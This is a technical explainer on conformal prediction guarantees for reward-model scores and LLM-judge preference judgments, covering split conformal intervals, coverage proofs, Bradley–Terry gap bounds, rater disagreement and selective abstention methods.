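# Conformal prediction guarantees for reward scores and preference judgments under covariate shift

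## Reward models, preference data and split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting a margin of error on a model's predictions. The user picks an error rate α, say 10%, and the method turns each prediction into a range or set of values that contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019, *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*). The guarantee holds for any model and any number of data points, but it requires the new case to resemble the labeled examples used to set the margin, in a sense defined precisely below.

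A reward model is trained on human ratings or comparisons to give a prompt and response a numerical score. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judgment, both to train a model and to choose among its answers. The scores come without error bars, which a conformal interval would supply. But training a language model against the scores changes the responses that the reward model has to score. Statisticians call a change in the inputs *covariate shift* when the distribution of labels for any given input stays the same, and the ordinary conformal guarantee does not cover it.

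### Ratings, comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Developers train and use most reward models as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments of responses and fit a reward model to these judgments. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model toward higher scores. In production, developers rarely go through these steps only once. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the preference data, evaluation prompts and reward models.

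A human judgment can be a rating or a comparison. For a rating, a labeler grades one response, for instance from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). For a comparison, the labeler marks which of two responses to the same prompt is better, often on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better"; an eight-point scale, which Anthropic used in early work, has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep any ratings as side information. Developers usually reduce even graded comparisons to binary labels before training, which discards the strength of the labeler's preference. The preferred response may also be poor, since the labeler only judged it better than the other one.

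Preference labels are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found 72% agreement in its training data, where chance would give 50%. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably irreducible. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that these questions have no unambiguous right answer, particularly when the two texts are similar, so labelers who understand the task the same way and try to be consistent still differ.

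The standard way to get from noisy comparisons to a numerical score is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a labeler choosing response 1 over response 2 depends only on the difference:

P(1 beats 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. For a feel of the scale, suppose that every pair were equally hard and that labelers judged independently. An agreement rate of 73% would then mean that each labeler picks the favored response about 84% of the time, which is a reward gap of about 1.65. (Real pairs vary a great deal in difficulty, so this is only an order of magnitude.)

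To fit the model, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and minimize the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

over the labeled pairs. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly with a gap of 1 costs 0.31, and the same pair ranked the wrong way round costs 1.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not affect the fit, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A Bradley–Terry score of 2.3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it need not indicate a better response than a score of 1.9 on another prompt. Ratings do not have this problem because the labeler reports a number on a fixed scale, so the worked example below assumes a reward model that predicts ratings.

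### Optimizing a policy against the reward model

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is a *policy*, a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. The setup is simpler than in games or robotics: one prompt, one complete response, one reward, and the episode is over. The policy before optimization is the *reference policy*, π_ref. Training usually looks for the policy that maximizes

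average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. If the optimized policy produces a response twice as often as the reference policy did, that response contributes log 2, or about 0.69 nats, each time it appears. The coefficient β scales this penalty, so a large β keeps the policy near its starting point and a small one lets the optimizer move it further to increase reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is a proxy fitted on a limited range of text. Lambert describes much of the research on RLHF as working out how to use a "KL budget".

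Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect without training. The system samples n responses from the language model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of responses the user sees, and one can measure its KL divergence from the reference policy just as for a trained policy. For conformal prediction, this change matters more than whether the weights were updated, because in both cases the reward model's own scores influence which responses reach the user.

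### The split conformal recipe

Suppose a developer has a reward model that predicts ratings from 1 to 5 and wants to know how far off its predictions tend to be. The version of conformal prediction most widely used in practice is *split conformal prediction*, which splits the labeled data into two parts. In the steps below, m is the number of examples in the second part.

1. Fit the reward model on the first part of the data, and then leave it alone.
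2. Take the second part, the *calibration set*, and compute a *nonconformity score* for each example, a number saying how badly the human label fits the model's prediction. The simplest choice is the absolute error, |human rating − predicted rating|.
3. Sort the m scores from smallest to largest and find the one of rank k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call its value q.
4. For a new prompt and response, report the interval from (prediction − q) to (prediction + q).

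With 99 calibration ratings and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the interval's half-width is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8, a new response with a predicted rating of 3.4 gets the interval from 2.6 to 4.2. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same method for language models that grade text on a 1–5 scale. On its two summarization datasets, the interval is meant to cover the average of three human ratings.

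The "+ 1" in the rank makes no difference with 99 labels, but it does with 10. Without it, the 90% interval would use the 9th smallest of the 10 errors, which covers a new case only 9 times in 11, or 82%, by the argument below. With it, the rank is ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, so the interval uses the largest error and covers a new case 10 times in 11. With 8 labels, the rank is 9, which exceeds the number of errors, so the only valid interval is the entire scale. A nontrivial interval at 90% therefore requires at least 9 labels.

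Any nonconformity score gives valid coverage, but the choice of score determines the shape and usefulness of the intervals. Absolute error gives every response an interval of the same width. Dividing the error by an estimate of how much ratings vary for that kind of input gives wider intervals where raters disagree more. For categorical labels, such as "A wins" and "B wins", a common score is minus the probability that the model assigns to the label, and the output is a set of labels instead of an interval.

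Holding out a calibration set leaves fewer labels for training. Full conformal prediction avoids this by using every example for both training and calibration. However, it has to refit the model for every candidate value of the new label, which is infeasible for a large language model.

### Why the interval covers the label

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives several proofs, the shortest of which is an argument about ranks. Let E₁, …, E_m be the errors on the calibration examples and E_(m+1) the error on the new case, which we cannot compute yet because the human rating is missing. We assume for now that no two errors are equal.

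1. The interval contains the human rating exactly when E_(m+1) ≤ q. This is just how step 4 of the recipe builds the interval.
2. E_(m+1) ≤ q exactly when the new error is among the k smallest of all m + 1 errors. If the new error is below q, at most k − 1 calibration errors lie below it, so its rank is k or better. If it is above q, at least k calibration errors lie below it, so its rank is k + 1 or worse.
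3. The new error is equally likely to have each of the ranks 1, 2, …, m + 1. *Exchangeability enters at this line and nowhere else.*
4. The probability of coverage is therefore k/(m + 1). Since k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this is at least 1 − α, and it exceeds 1 − α by no more than 1/(m + 1).

For 99 ratings, the probability is 90/100, exactly the target. Ties between errors can raise coverage above the upper limit in step 4 but cannot lower it below 1 − α.

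*Exchangeability* means that the joint distribution of the m calibration examples and the new example does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though those are not independent. Most published tests of the method satisfy the condition in the second way, by randomly splitting a dataset into a calibration set and a test set. A deployed system's new examples do not come from such a split, and once a developer has optimized a policy against the reward model, there is no reason to expect the new response to resemble a random draw from the old pool.

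Step 3 also requires the developer to fix the reward model without looking at the calibration labels. Each error is then the same function of its own example, so shuffling the examples only shuffles the errors. A developer can easily violate this requirement by accident. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, an analyst keeps whichever of two fitted models has the lower error on the calibration set, then uses the same set to build the interval. The guarantee no longer holds, even though the data are exchangeable, because the choice favors the model whose calibration errors happened to be small.

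### What "distribution-free" means

The guarantee is called *distribution-free* because its proof does not assume that errors follow a bell curve, that ratings vary smoothly with the text, that the Bradley–Terry model is true, or that the reward model is accurate. The guarantee also holds at every sample size, whereas many guarantees in classical statistics hold only in the limit of infinite data.

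"Distribution-free" means that the guarantee holds for any data distribution, provided the calibration examples and the new case both come from it. The guarantee does not carry over to a new case from a different distribution, and it does not ensure that the interval is informative. A reward model that outputs random numbers also gets a valid 90% interval, but one that probably spans most of the rating scale. Even a procedure with no model or data can reach 90% coverage, by returning the whole scale with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise. Coverage figures are therefore of little use without the interval widths.

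### Coverage on average, for one input, and for one calibration set

The probability in the proof is *marginal coverage*, the probability that the interval contains the label, averaged over new cases and calibration sets. Coverage can be lower than this average for some kinds of cases or for a particular calibration set.

Marginal coverage is an average over new cases, so it can hide low coverage on some kinds of prompt. Suppose that 80% of prompts are casual questions, on which the intervals contain the human rating 95% of the time, and 20% are hard technical questions, on which they do so 70% of the time. Marginal coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, the nominal level, but a user who asks only technical questions sees three times the nominal error rate. This user would want *conditional coverage*, a probability of at least 1 − α for each particular prompt and response. For continuously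 varying inputs, no method can guarantee that without further assumptions, except by giving useless intervals. The developer can get coverage within a few groups named in advance by computing a separate q from each group's calibration labels, but this requires enough labels in every group, which raises the labeling cost.

The second average is over calibration sets, but a developer has only one. Once the 99 labels are collected, q is fixed, and so is the long-run share of new cases that the intervals cover. This share, called *calibration-conditional coverage*, may be above or below 90%, depending on which cases were drawn for calibration. If the draws are independent and from one distribution, and no errors are tied, the distribution of this share over possible calibration sets is known exactly. The share equals the fraction of the population's errors that lie below q, which is the k-th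 smallest of the m calibration errors. Replacing each calibration error with the fraction of the population's errors below it gives m independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The k-th smallest of these is the share covered, and it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and m + 1 − k.

| Calibration labels | Rank used | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of calibration sets |
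|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 90th | Beta(90, 10) | 0.030 | 84.7% to 94.4% |
| 1,000 | 901st | Beta(901, 100) | 0.0095 | 88.4% to 91.5% |

With 99 labels, one developer in twenty gets "90%" intervals that cover less than 84.7% of new cases, and about 46% of developers get coverage below 90%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives poor coverage. The spread shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about four times as many.

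A developer can reduce this risk by using a higher rank. With 99 labels, taking the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th cuts the chance of true coverage below 90% from 46% to about 2.5%. The intervals get wider, and average coverage rises to 95%. This remedy and the Beta distribution both require independent draws. Exchangeability alone guarantees only marginal coverage, because exchangeable data can be dependent in ways that make an entire calibration set unrepresentative.

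Coverage measured on real data also varies because the test set is finite. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that measured coverage follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which is wider than the Beta. With 99 calibration labels and 100 test labels, the standard deviation rises from 0.030 to 0.042. A single test that finds 85% coverage instead of the expected 90% is therefore only a little over one standard deviation off, which is weak evidence that exchangeability has failed.

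## What an interval for a reward score covers

In the worked example above, the interval from 2.6 to 4.2 covers a human rating, because the calibration labels were human ratings. "The reward" of a response can also mean the hidden, or latent, reward in the Bradley–Terry model, or the real quality of the response, such as whether the code runs or the medical advice is sound. Conformal prediction needs calibration examples with observed labels, so it usually applies directly only to the rating. A guarantee for the latent reward needs a further assumption about how rewards produce choices, and a guarantee for quality needs an assumption about how far raters' judgments differ from it.

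### Raters' judgments and real quality

The errors that set the interval's width are measured against raters' labels. Suppose raters overrate long answers by half a point and the reward model has learned to do the same. Its errors against their ratings are then small, so the interval is narrow. The interval for a long answer is half a point too high, but a coverage test on held-out ratings would not reveal this. In Sheng and colleagues' example of essay grading, if teachers mark down certain linguistic styles, intervals calibrated on their marks will carry the same bias.

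When raters disagree, the developer also has to decide whose judgment the interval should cover. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, studied skin conditions on which dermatologists often disagreed. Calibration usually uses one voted label per case, but sets calibrated this way for 72% coverage fell short by about 10% on average against the experts' annotations. The same can happen with ratings. If three of five raters give a response a 4 and two give it a 3, the set {4} always covers the majority rating but covers a randomly chosen rater's rating only 60% of the time. Stutz and colleagues propose drawing several labels for each calibration example, in proportion to the experts' opinions. This corrects the shortfall, but the guarantee still concerns expert opinion, since nobody observed the patients' actual conditions.

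The choice of label also limits how narrow an interval can be. Suppose individual ratings of a response are normally distributed around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Even if a reward model predicted the mean perfectly, the interval would have to be ±1.3 points to cover a single rater's rating 90% of the time. To cover the average of three raters' ratings as often, it would have to be only ±0.8 points.

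To build an interval that covers quality, the developer needs information from outside the calibration set. Suppose the developer knew that ratings lie within 0.5 points of the real quality for at least 95% of responses. The interval widened by 0.5 on each side, to 2.1–4.7, would then cover the quality with probability at least 85%, since the rating interval fails at most 10% of the time and the 0.5-point margin at most 5%. Nobody can estimate that margin from the ratings alone. But if someone can check the quality directly, for example by running unit tests on code, the developer can calibrate on the test results instead of the ratings.

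### Intervals for ratings by language-model judges

Most of the evidence on rating intervals comes from language-model judges, which are general-purpose models prompted to grade a text. Conformal prediction uses only a model's outputs, so it works the same way for a judge as for a trained reward model. Sheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as judges. They recorded each judge's log probability for every possible rating from 1 to 5 and fed these five numbers to nine conformal methods, with a target coverage of 90%. The data were 1,600 news summaries from the SummEval benchmark and 1,400 dialogue summaries, rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, plus four reasoning datasets of about 200 examples each. They repeated every test on 30 random splits, using half of the data for calibration and half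 for testing.

R2CCP, the method that Sheng and colleagues judged the best compromise, estimates the whole distribution of the human rating from the judge's five numbers. On SummEval with GPT-4o mini, it covered 89% to 91% of human ratings on each of the four criteria, close to the target. The rating scale spans only 4 points, and the average interval was 0.69 points wide for consistency, 1.97 for relevance (about half the scale) and 2.62 for coherence.

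Coverage was worse on the reasoning datasets. With GPT-4o mini, R2CCP covered 84% to 86% of the labels and CHR covered only 69% to 79%. CQR covered more than 95%, but its intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide, close to the entire scale. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small datasets led to poor calibration. However, small samples alone should not have this effect, because the conformal guarantee holds at every sample size. Averaged over 30 random splits, a valid method should cover at least 90%, give or take about one percentage point. Coverage may have been low because the same labels were used both to fit the interval model and to set the width, which would violate the condition in step 3 of the proof.

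Human ratings take only certain values, but an interval's endpoints can fall between them. For example, an average of three whole-number ratings can be 4 or 4.33 but not 4.2. Sheng and colleagues therefore move each endpoint to a possible rating. Moving an endpoint inward to the nearest possible rating removes no labels, so coverage stays the same, and moving it outward can only add labels. Coverage can therefore rise with little change in average width. For one method on one reasoning dataset, it rose from 86% to 96% while the width stayed at 1.91. The adjustment does not restore a guarantee that the original interval lacked.

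The adjustment widens intervals more on a coarser scale. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested judges that grade answers about images in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, using whole-number ratings from a single annotator. For one judge, the adjustment raised coverage from 90% to 98% and the average width from 3.05 to 3.60 points out of 4. Moving endpoints only inward would have kept coverage at 90% with narrower intervals. Before adjustment, this judge's average width ranged from 2.08 points on image aesthetics to 3.50 on infographics. On a captioning benchmark with several annotators per item, intervals were 4.5 times narrower. Both the task and the label quality differ in that comparison, so it does not isolate the effect of either, but less noisy labels should narrow the interval, as in the calculation with three raters above.

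Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used a simpler procedure on 240 of the SummEval summaries. They took the judge's whole-number score as the prediction, the rounded mean of three human ratings as the label, and the absolute error as the nonconformity score. The output is a set of possible ratings. Coverage of the 90% sets exceeded 90% in all 16 combinations of judge and criterion. Across the four judges, the sets contained on average about 3.0 of the five ratings for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for fluency and consistency, so the sets for fluency and consistency excluded almost no ratings.

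These results seem to contradict those of Sheng and colleagues, who found the narrowest intervals on exactly the criteria with the largest sets here. Both studies used GPT-4o mini:

| SummEval criterion | Width after refitting to human ratings (maximum 4 points) | Set size from the judge's raw score (maximum 5 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.69 | 4.76 |
| Fluency | 0.92 | 4.99 |
| Relevance | 1.97 | 3.17 |
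| Coherence | 2.62 | 4.51 |

The likely explanation is the raw score. The summaries in SummEval are almost uniformly fluent, so human ratings of fluency vary little, but GPT-4o mini's raw fluency scores were off by 2 points on average in the tests by Sheng and colleagues. An interval around the raw score has to be wide enough to cover that offset. Their methods remove most of the offset by first learning how the judge's outputs relate to human ratings. Using the midpoint of the resulting interval as the score cut the mean squared error on fluency from 3.9 to 0.44, but the midpoint's rank correlation with human ratings was still only about 0.33. A narrow interval therefore doesn't prove that the judge can tell a good response from a bad one, because the interval can be narrow just because the human ratings barely vary.

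Gupta and Kumar also propose using set size to judge how far to trust an individual score. Pooled across all judges and criteria, set size had a rank correlation of +0.576 with the judge's actual error. Within single criteria the correlation was much weaker: +0.34 for consistency, +0.16 for coherence, +0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. So most of the pooled figure probably reflects differences between criteria. This is because, once calibration has fixed the half-width q for a judge and a criterion, set size depends only on the judge's score. With q = 1, a score of 2, 3 or 4 gives a set of three ratings, and a score of 1 or 5 gives a set of two because the scale ends there. Gupta and Kumar suggest accepting a score when its set has at most two ratings. With q = 1, that rule accepts exactly the 1s and the 5s, whether or not those scores are reliable. To warn usefully about an individual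 response, the method needs a nonconformity score that varies with the input, such as the scaled error described earlier.

Using several judges does not change which label the interval covers. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) averages the endpoints of several judges' intervals, then recalibrates the result on held-out human ratings. The guarantee comes from this recalibration, so coverage of human ratings holds even if the judges share a bias, but recalibration does not correct bias in the human ratings themselves.

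### From preference sets to latent reward gaps

A developer choosing between two responses needs the difference between their rewards, and two separate rating intervals bound it only loosely. Suppose the predicted ratings are 3.4 and 3.7, each with a 90% interval of ±0.8. Both intervals hold at once with probability at least 80%, so the difference lies between −1.3 and 1.9 with at least that probability. Most reward models also learn from comparisons rather than ratings, so there may be no observed number to calibrate on. The natural target is then the latent gap g = r(x, A) − r(x, B) between responses A and B to the same prompt, but nobody observes this gap.

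Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, developed a method called LatentCP for hidden quantities of this kind. One of their examples is wildfires, where records give the number of fires in an area but not the underlying rate at which fires start there. The method calibrates a set for the observable outcome and then asks which hidden values would usually produce an outcome inside it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply this to preferences in order to train a policy. For a pair of responses the construction has three steps:

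1. Choose the error rate α allowed for the gap and a smaller error rate γ for the preference. Both choices must be independent of the calibration data.
2. Use calibration comparisons to build a conformal set C that contains the rater's choice with probability at least 1 − γ. It can contain "A preferred", "B preferred", both or neither.
3. For every candidate gap g, use the Bradley–Terry model to compute the probability that a rater's choice would fall inside C. Keep g if this probability is at least 1 − γ/α.

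The set of surviving gaps contains the true gap g* with probability at least 1 − α. To prove this, let R be the probability, under g*, that a rater's choice falls outside C. R depends on the calibration set and the new pair.

1. The average of R is at most γ. If the model is correct, the new rater's choice really is a draw from the distribution that g* implies. The average of R is then just the probability that the new choice falls outside C, which conformal coverage limits to γ.
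2. The construction drops g* only if R > γ/α.
3. R is never negative, so it can exceed γ/α at most a fraction α of the time. Otherwise its average would be larger than α × γ/α = γ. This is Markov's inequality.

The conditions resemble those for ordinary split conformal prediction. The pairs, together with their hidden gaps, must be exchangeable, and the raters' choices must be independent given the pairs and gaps. Step 1 also relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which ordinary split conformal prediction does not need.

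Take α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05. The threshold is 1 − 0.05/0.2 = 0.75. Suppose that C contains only "A preferred". A gap g survives if σ(g) ≥ 0.75, which means g ≥ log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.10. The general formula is log((α − γ)/γ). If C contains only "B preferred", the gap must be at most −log 3. If C contains both outcomes, every gap puts probability 1 inside it and nothing is ruled out. (If C is empty, no gap would survive, and Liu, Xu and colleagues then keep all of them.)

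At most 20% of pairs can have a true gap below log 3 and a set C that contains only "A preferred". Raters choose B on such a pair more than a quarter of the time. If these pairs made up more than 20% of the total, raters would make a choice outside C more than 5% of the time, which would violate the conformal guarantee.

The result is weaker than an ordinary error bar. It takes only three forms: the gap is at least log 3, at most −log 3, or anything. The first form has no upper limit, so it allows a gap of 1.2 or 12. The reward model's margin affects the result only through C. Noisy raters make the third form common. If raters chose the favored response 84% of the time on every pair, as in the rough calculation from labeler agreement above, a set with a single outcome would miss at least 16% of choices. To keep the overall miss rate at 5%, the method could return such sets for at most 31%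 of pairs, and it would give no information about the gap for the other 69% or more.

### When the preference model is wrong

The construction needs the Bradley–Terry model to turn a gap into a probability, so an error in that model damages the guarantee. Liu and colleagues quantify the damage. Let Δ be the average distance between the raters' actual choice probabilities and those that the true gap implies under the model. For two outcomes, the distance is just the difference in the probability of choosing A. In step 1 of the proof, R can now be larger than the actual probability of a choice outside C, by at most this distance, so its average is at most γ + Δ. Markov's inequality then gives

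probability of missing the true gap ≤ (γ + Δ) / (γ/α) = α(1 + Δ/γ).

With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, an average error of 5 percentage points in the choice probabilities doubles the bound from 20% to 40%. At 20 points the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. A smaller γ allows a stronger conclusion when C has a single outcome, but it makes the bound more sensitive to errors in the model, as the table shows for α = 0.2:

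| γ | Gap if C contains only "A preferred" | Bound on misses if Δ = 0 | Bound on misses if Δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | at least 2.94 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.02 | at least 2.20 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.05 | at least 1.10 | 20% | 28% |
| 0.10 | at least 0 | 20% | 24% |
| 0.15 | at least −1.10 | 20% | 23% |

A smaller γ also makes C include both outcomes more often, so it does not necessarily make the results more informative, even when the model is correct. At γ = α/2, the default in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a set containing only "A preferred" establishes only that A's reward is at least as high as B's.

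Whether Δ is small depends on how the gap is defined. For a single pair, the Bradley–Terry model can fit any choice probability strictly between 0 and 1, because each one equals σ(g) for some g. If a developer defines the gap as the log-odds that raters choose A, then Δ = 0 automatically, but the gap measures only how often raters choose A.

The model becomes restrictive once the gap must be a difference between two scores that also apply in other comparisons. If the log-odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, they must be 2 for A over C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reports larger violations of this rule than sampling noise would explain in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. No assignment of scores can reproduce such votes, but developers can still fit the model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*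 (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the fit then approaches the choice probabilities that the model allows and that are closest to the data in KL divergence, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The fitted reward therefore depends partly on which pairs the developer collected.

The fit can reverse a ranking. In an example by Xing, A is better than B, B is better than C, and most raters favor the better response in every pair. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, perhaps because C's flaw is much easier to spot next to B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from each pair gives B a higher score than A.

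Xing separates the reward that raters would assign after full deliberation from the reward that their quick choices imply. In this model, the log-odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus the difference between the two responses' deliberative rewards, multiplied by an attention factor. Raters may split evenly because the responses are about equally good, or because an important difference is hard to see. With a reward difference of 3, an attention factor of 0.1 and no default tendency, raters choose the better response only 57% of the time.

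The default tendency is the more serious problem for a conformal guarantee. Suppose B is better by 1 on deliberation, but A is longer and raters' liking for length adds 3 to A's log-odds. Fully attentive raters then have log-odds of 2 for choosing A, so they choose it 88% of the time. If C contains only "A preferred", the LatentCP set keeps gaps of at least 1.10. The set includes the gap of 2 implied by the raters' choices but excludes the deliberative gap of −1. If 5% of pairs were like this and the model were exact on the rest, Δ would be about 0.03 and the bound on missing the deliberative gap would rise from 20% to 32%.

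A consistent preference for longer responses also passes the test for cycles, because Bradley–Terry scores can represent it perfectly. Xing proves more generally that, for any assignment of deliberative rewards, some pattern of default tendencies reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. More comparisons of the same kind therefore cannot reveal the bias. The developer would need to calibrate on labels from a more careful evaluation, such as one by experts with more time or fact-checking tools.

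## Guarantees for pairwise preference judgments

Often a developer only wants to know which of two responses a rater would choose, not how far apart their rewards are. Raters' choices are observable, so the conformal set that LatentCP builds from calibration comparisons is enough, and the developer doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. As before, the set can contain one outcome, both or neither.

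### Prediction sets for a comparison

Suppose a reward model or judge gives each outcome a probability, and an outcome's nonconformity score is 1 minus that probability. With 99 calibration comparisons and α = 0.1, the cutoff q is again the 90th smallest score, and the set for a new pair contains every outcome whose score is at most q. If q = 0.8, a pair on which the model gives A a probability of 0.85 gets the set "A preferred", because B's score of 0.85 is above the cutoff. A pair with a probability of 0.7 for A gets both outcomes. The set can be empty only if q is below 0.5, which happens when the model gave the rater's choice a probability above 0.5 in at least 90 of the 99 calibration comparisons. An empty set then indicates that the model's prediction is uncertain, not that the pair is a tie.

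As the LatentCP example showed, disagreement among raters limits how often such a method can commit to one outcome. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the likelier answer in every pair, and that the set has to contain a randomly chosen rater's choice 90% of the time. If a share s of the sets have one outcome, the overall miss rate is at least 0.3s, and keeping it at or below 0.1 requires s ≤ 1/3. (Empty sets always miss, so they use up the allowance even faster.)

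The method must therefore return both outcomes for at least two thirds of pairs. In general, if a share a of raters back the likelier answer, the minimum is 1 − α/(1 − a). A better reward model can't lower this minimum, because it is calculated for a model that always identifies the likelier answer. The standard recipe would do worse here. If a model correctly assigned probability 0.7 to the likelier answer in every pair, the recipe would almost always set the cutoff at 0.7 and so return both outcomes for every pair.

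Less noisy labels reduce the need for "both", although the set then covers a panel's verdict instead of one rater's choice. If three raters vote independently, the majority picks the more likely answer 78% of the time, and the minimum share of "both" falls from 67% to 54%. With five raters, it falls to 39%. Variation between pairs also helps if the model can tell clear pairs from contested ones. If raters agree 95% of the time on half of the pairs and 60% on the other half, the method can return a single answer for every clear pair and needs "both" for only about 31% of all pairs.

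### Bounding the error rate among accepted judgments

A set with both outcomes is useless to someone who needs a decision. Selective methods let the system abstain instead, and bound the error rate among the judgments it accepts:

P(the judge's pick differs from the human label, given that the system accepts the pick) ≤ α.

This differs from coverage. In the example with 70% agreement, a method that returned one outcome for a third of pairs and both for the rest would have 90% coverage, yet its one-outcome sets would be wrong 30% of the time. A selective method with α = 0.1 would have to abstain on every pair, because no group of pairs has an error rate below 30%. Accuracy differs from both because it averages over all pairs, including those on which the judge does no better than chance. For example, a judge with 78% accuracy may be right 90% of the time on half of the pairs.

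A system that always abstains satisfies the bound trivially, so the share of cases accepted matters as much here as interval width does for ratings. (Papers on selective methods usually call this share "coverage", which invites confusion with the conformal term.)

The human label is often pooled, for example by majority vote. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that comparing judges with pooled labels often makes the judges appear to match or surpass humans on items where raters disagree. When the judges were compared with a matched human baseline, humans led overall on all three benchmarks tested. A bound on disagreement with the pooled label is therefore not evidence that the judge is better than a single rater.

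### A bound that holds for most calibration sets

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced selective guarantees for language-model judges. Its confidence score, Simulated Annotators, comes from prompting the judge five times, each time with a different set of five example judgments, ideally all from one human annotator. The method averages the judge's probability of preferring each response across the five prompts and uses the larger average as its confidence.

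This score tracks accuracy much better than the judge's raw probability. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses, GPT-4-turbo's average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.217 to 0.095. It also fell to 0.113 when the example judgments were random, so most of the improvement probably comes from averaging over several prompts with examples, not from imitating particular people.

The calibration step chooses a confidence threshold above which the system accepts the judge's pick:

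1. Start with a high threshold and count the accepted calibration pairs on which the judge disagrees with the human label.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate from the binomial distribution. It falls below the true rate with probability at most δ.
3. If the bound is at most α, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

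With α = δ = 0.1, a threshold that accepts 100 calibration pairs passes only if the judge is wrong on five or fewer. A threshold that accepts fewer than 22 pairs can't pass even if the judge makes no mistakes, so the first threshold tested has to be low enough to accept at least 22.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the error rate among accepted judgments is at most α. This guarantee is stronger than a bound on the average over calibration sets, and it requires independent draws. Testing many thresholds does not weaken it, because the procedure can end on a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α only if it passes the first such threshold on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. The list must be fixed in advance, but the error rate need not fall steadily as confidence rises. If the confidence score ranks cases badly, the procedure stops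 early and accepts fewer cases.

To save money, Jung and colleagues pass each pair to Mistral-7B first, then to GPT-3.5-turbo if Mistral-7B's confidence is too low, and finally to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5-turbo's is too. They calibrate each judge on the pairs still undecided when they reach it, allotting each judge a third of δ. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it exceeds α only if at least one of them does.

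They repeated each test on 1,000 random splits, with about 400 to 500 calibration pairs and δ = 0.1:

| Data | Target error rate | GPT-4-turbo's error rate without abstention | Share accepted by the cascade | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 10% | 21% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 15% | 22% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (chat responses, with ties) | 20% | 37% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

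The success rates are almost exactly the guaranteed 90%. Choosing the threshold from the observed error rate without a confidence bound accepted a similar share of summaries with GPT-4-turbo (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

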